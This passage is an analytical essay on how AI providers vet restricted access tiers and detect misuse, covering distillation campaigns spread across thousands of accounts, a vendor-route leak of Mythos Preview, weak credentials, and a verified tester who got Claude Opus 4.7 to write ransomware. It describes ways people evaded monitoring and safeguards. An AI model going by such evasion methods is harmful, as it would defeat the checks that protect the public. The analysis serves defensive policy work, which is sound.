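The distillation campaigns are closer to adverse selection, because the operators affiliated with Alibaba already intended to copy Claude when they opened accounts under false identities. But they were seeking access to the general tier, and nobody had vetted them.

At its peak, the Alibaba campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account, which a busy coding agent might also produce. Moonshot's relay is even harder to detect from individual accounts, because its requests were spread across 5,380 accounts, an average of fewer than six per account per day. A provider can detect either campaign only by linking accounts, and Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation before acting, instead of banning them one by one.

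Banning individual accounts is a weak penalty, as the Alibaba case shows. When Anthropic closed a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. At an illustrative price of $20 per account, replacing all 5,000 would cost $100,000, far less than developing a leading model.

Misuse is hard to count by account when the person making a request is not the account holder. A Moonshot customer, probably affiliated with the Chinese military, asked what seemed to be Moonshot's model Kimi to analyse surveillance footage of one person, and Moonshot passed the request to Claude. The customer had not chosen Claude or any tier of it, so the request shows neither adverse selection nor moral hazard, yet it would appear in Anthropic's records as misuse by an account holder. In another case, more than a dozen unrelated customers of a reseller shared one account, and one of them used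 it to write a complete grant application for research on pox viruses in about an hour. A misuse rate based on accounts would count all those customers as one user.

Identity checks at sign-up suit this problem because it is harder to invent 5,000 convincing people than 5,000 email addresses. Anthropic can now demand identification when it sees signs of resale or use from an unsupported country. But according to Techzine, the identity policy it announced in June did not apply to business customers, including those who use the API. In October the company still warned in its share filing that customer verification varies by access channel, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Identity checks can also be beaten. The Russian-speaking extortionist got past those of financial exchanges and online marketplaces and built up a stock of accounts there.

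### The reported leak of Mythos Preview

On 21 April 2026, Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview since the day Anthropic announced it. Bloomberg relied on one unnamed person and on documents it had seen. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* that one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group had not used the model for cyberattacks.

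Anthropic confirmed it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's systems. It told CBS News it had found no breach beyond the vendor and no damage to its own systems (*Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*). The September cases cover the same months and include no misuse of Mythos, so Anthropic evidently did not count this episode as misuse.

The people in the forum were never approved, so their use of the model is not evidence of whom the vetting attracts. The contractor's case would be moral hazard if the contractor was trustworthy when hired and later gave in to an opportunity, or adverse selection if the contractor took the job to get at the models. It is unclear from the public accounts which happened.

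Monitoring the content of requests would probably have missed the group. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that its members stuck to simple tasks, such as building websites, to avoid Anthropic's notice. It would have been more useful to check who was sending each request and to set tighter limits on what a vendor's staff could access.

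David Lindner, a security executive, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was nearly inevitable because thousands of people at the 40 or so companies in the launch group probably had access. The arithmetic supports this. If 3,000 people have access and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of letting an outsider in, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.999^3000 ≈ 95%

A cap on users per organisation doesn't limit the overall risk of a leak if the number of organisations keeps growing. With 75 users, the limit for Red Team Access, one organisation has about a 7 percent chance of a leak, but 40 such organisations have 3,000 users, which brings the chance back to 95 percent. The reported leak also came through a vendor, whose staff such a cap would not have covered.

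### Genuine credentials

Anthropic reports that an attacker linked to ShinyHunters broke into and extorted two companies. The attacker claimed to have collected payments of $2,000 and $5,000 from them through HackerOne, a bug bounty platform.

If the claim is true, it undermines bug bounty records as a credential. Bug bounty hunters can apply for Defense Access, and Anthropic lists bounty profiles as evidence applicants can link to. Screening works only if the evidence is expensive for a malicious applicant to get, and this attacker earned $7,000 from the bounties. Even a reviewer who called the two companies might have heard a good reference.

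Anthropic has not suggested that this person applied to a vetted programme. Applying would have been an example of adverse selection, and the application would have had a fair chance of succeeding because Defense Access requires so little of individuals. The identity check might still have deterred the attacker. After approval, the best control would be to compare what a member tests with the published rules of the bounty programmes they say they work on.

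In the biology cases, Anthropic says the people involved were working scientists and does not claim they meant harm. In one case, the grant application suggested that the researchers were civilians, but a military institute was to do the work. Anthropic cites the Soviet biological weapons programme Biopreparat, in which most scientists believed they were doing basic or defensive research. A vetting interview could not have identified those scientists, even if they had answered honestly. The provider would have to vet the institution as well. Anthropic proposes combining signals about accounts and institutions with data retention.

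Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. So refusing everyone from those institutions would turn away mostly harmless work.

One case looks more like moral hazard because the misuse started months after sign-up. A small team of Russian freelancers opened accounts in late 2025 and early 2026, and in mid-May 2026 began using Claude to write software for a swarm of attack drones. A new contract could also explain the change. They used eight of their nine accounts only for ordinary freelance work. They claimed to have Russian state funding, which Anthropic could not confirm. A check of their purposes at sign-up would have found little, but a reliable location check would have kept them out, since Anthropic does not offer Claude in Russia. Continued monitoring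 caught them.

### Have approved members misused a vetted tier?

As of early December 2026, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published a case in which an approved member of a vetted tier used that access to harm someone. The closest example is a test described in Helton (2026), *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*. Helton joined the earlier version of Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program in April. Approval took a few days and came with a warning that ransomware was still prohibited, but Helton then got Claude Opus 4.7 to write ransomware.

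Helton's test shows that the tier gave members more than its rules allowed, and the remedy is a filter that enforces the rules after approval. The test shows neither adverse selection nor moral hazard, because Helton attacked nobody. Helton also called the vetting not "exactly robust". A German blogger got through it in a day in September (van de Meer (2026), in *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*). An honest applicant's quick approval suggests that applicants had to do little to pass, though speed alone doesn't prove that a check is weak. Anthropic has since replaced the programme with its three levels.

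The clearest public example of mistaken approval is still OpenAI's verification error in August. Auditing a sample of approvals by hand would be the natural safeguard against such errors. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says its checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

The lack of published cases is weak evidence that vetted members behave well. Victims can tell that they were attacked, but they can rarely tell which AI system the attacker used and never which tier, so almost every published case would have to come from the provider. The provider may not have the records either. For example, the platform behind the military-linked grant application sent its researchers' requests through a service that kept no data.

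If a provider publishes a case of misuse by an approved member, the most useful detail will be when the member began planning it. A member who had chosen a victim before applying got past the vetting, but if the first suspicious request came a year after approval, it may be that no entry check could have caught the member. To tell these cases apart, the provider would need to keep the original application and enough of the member's early requests to compare with later ones.
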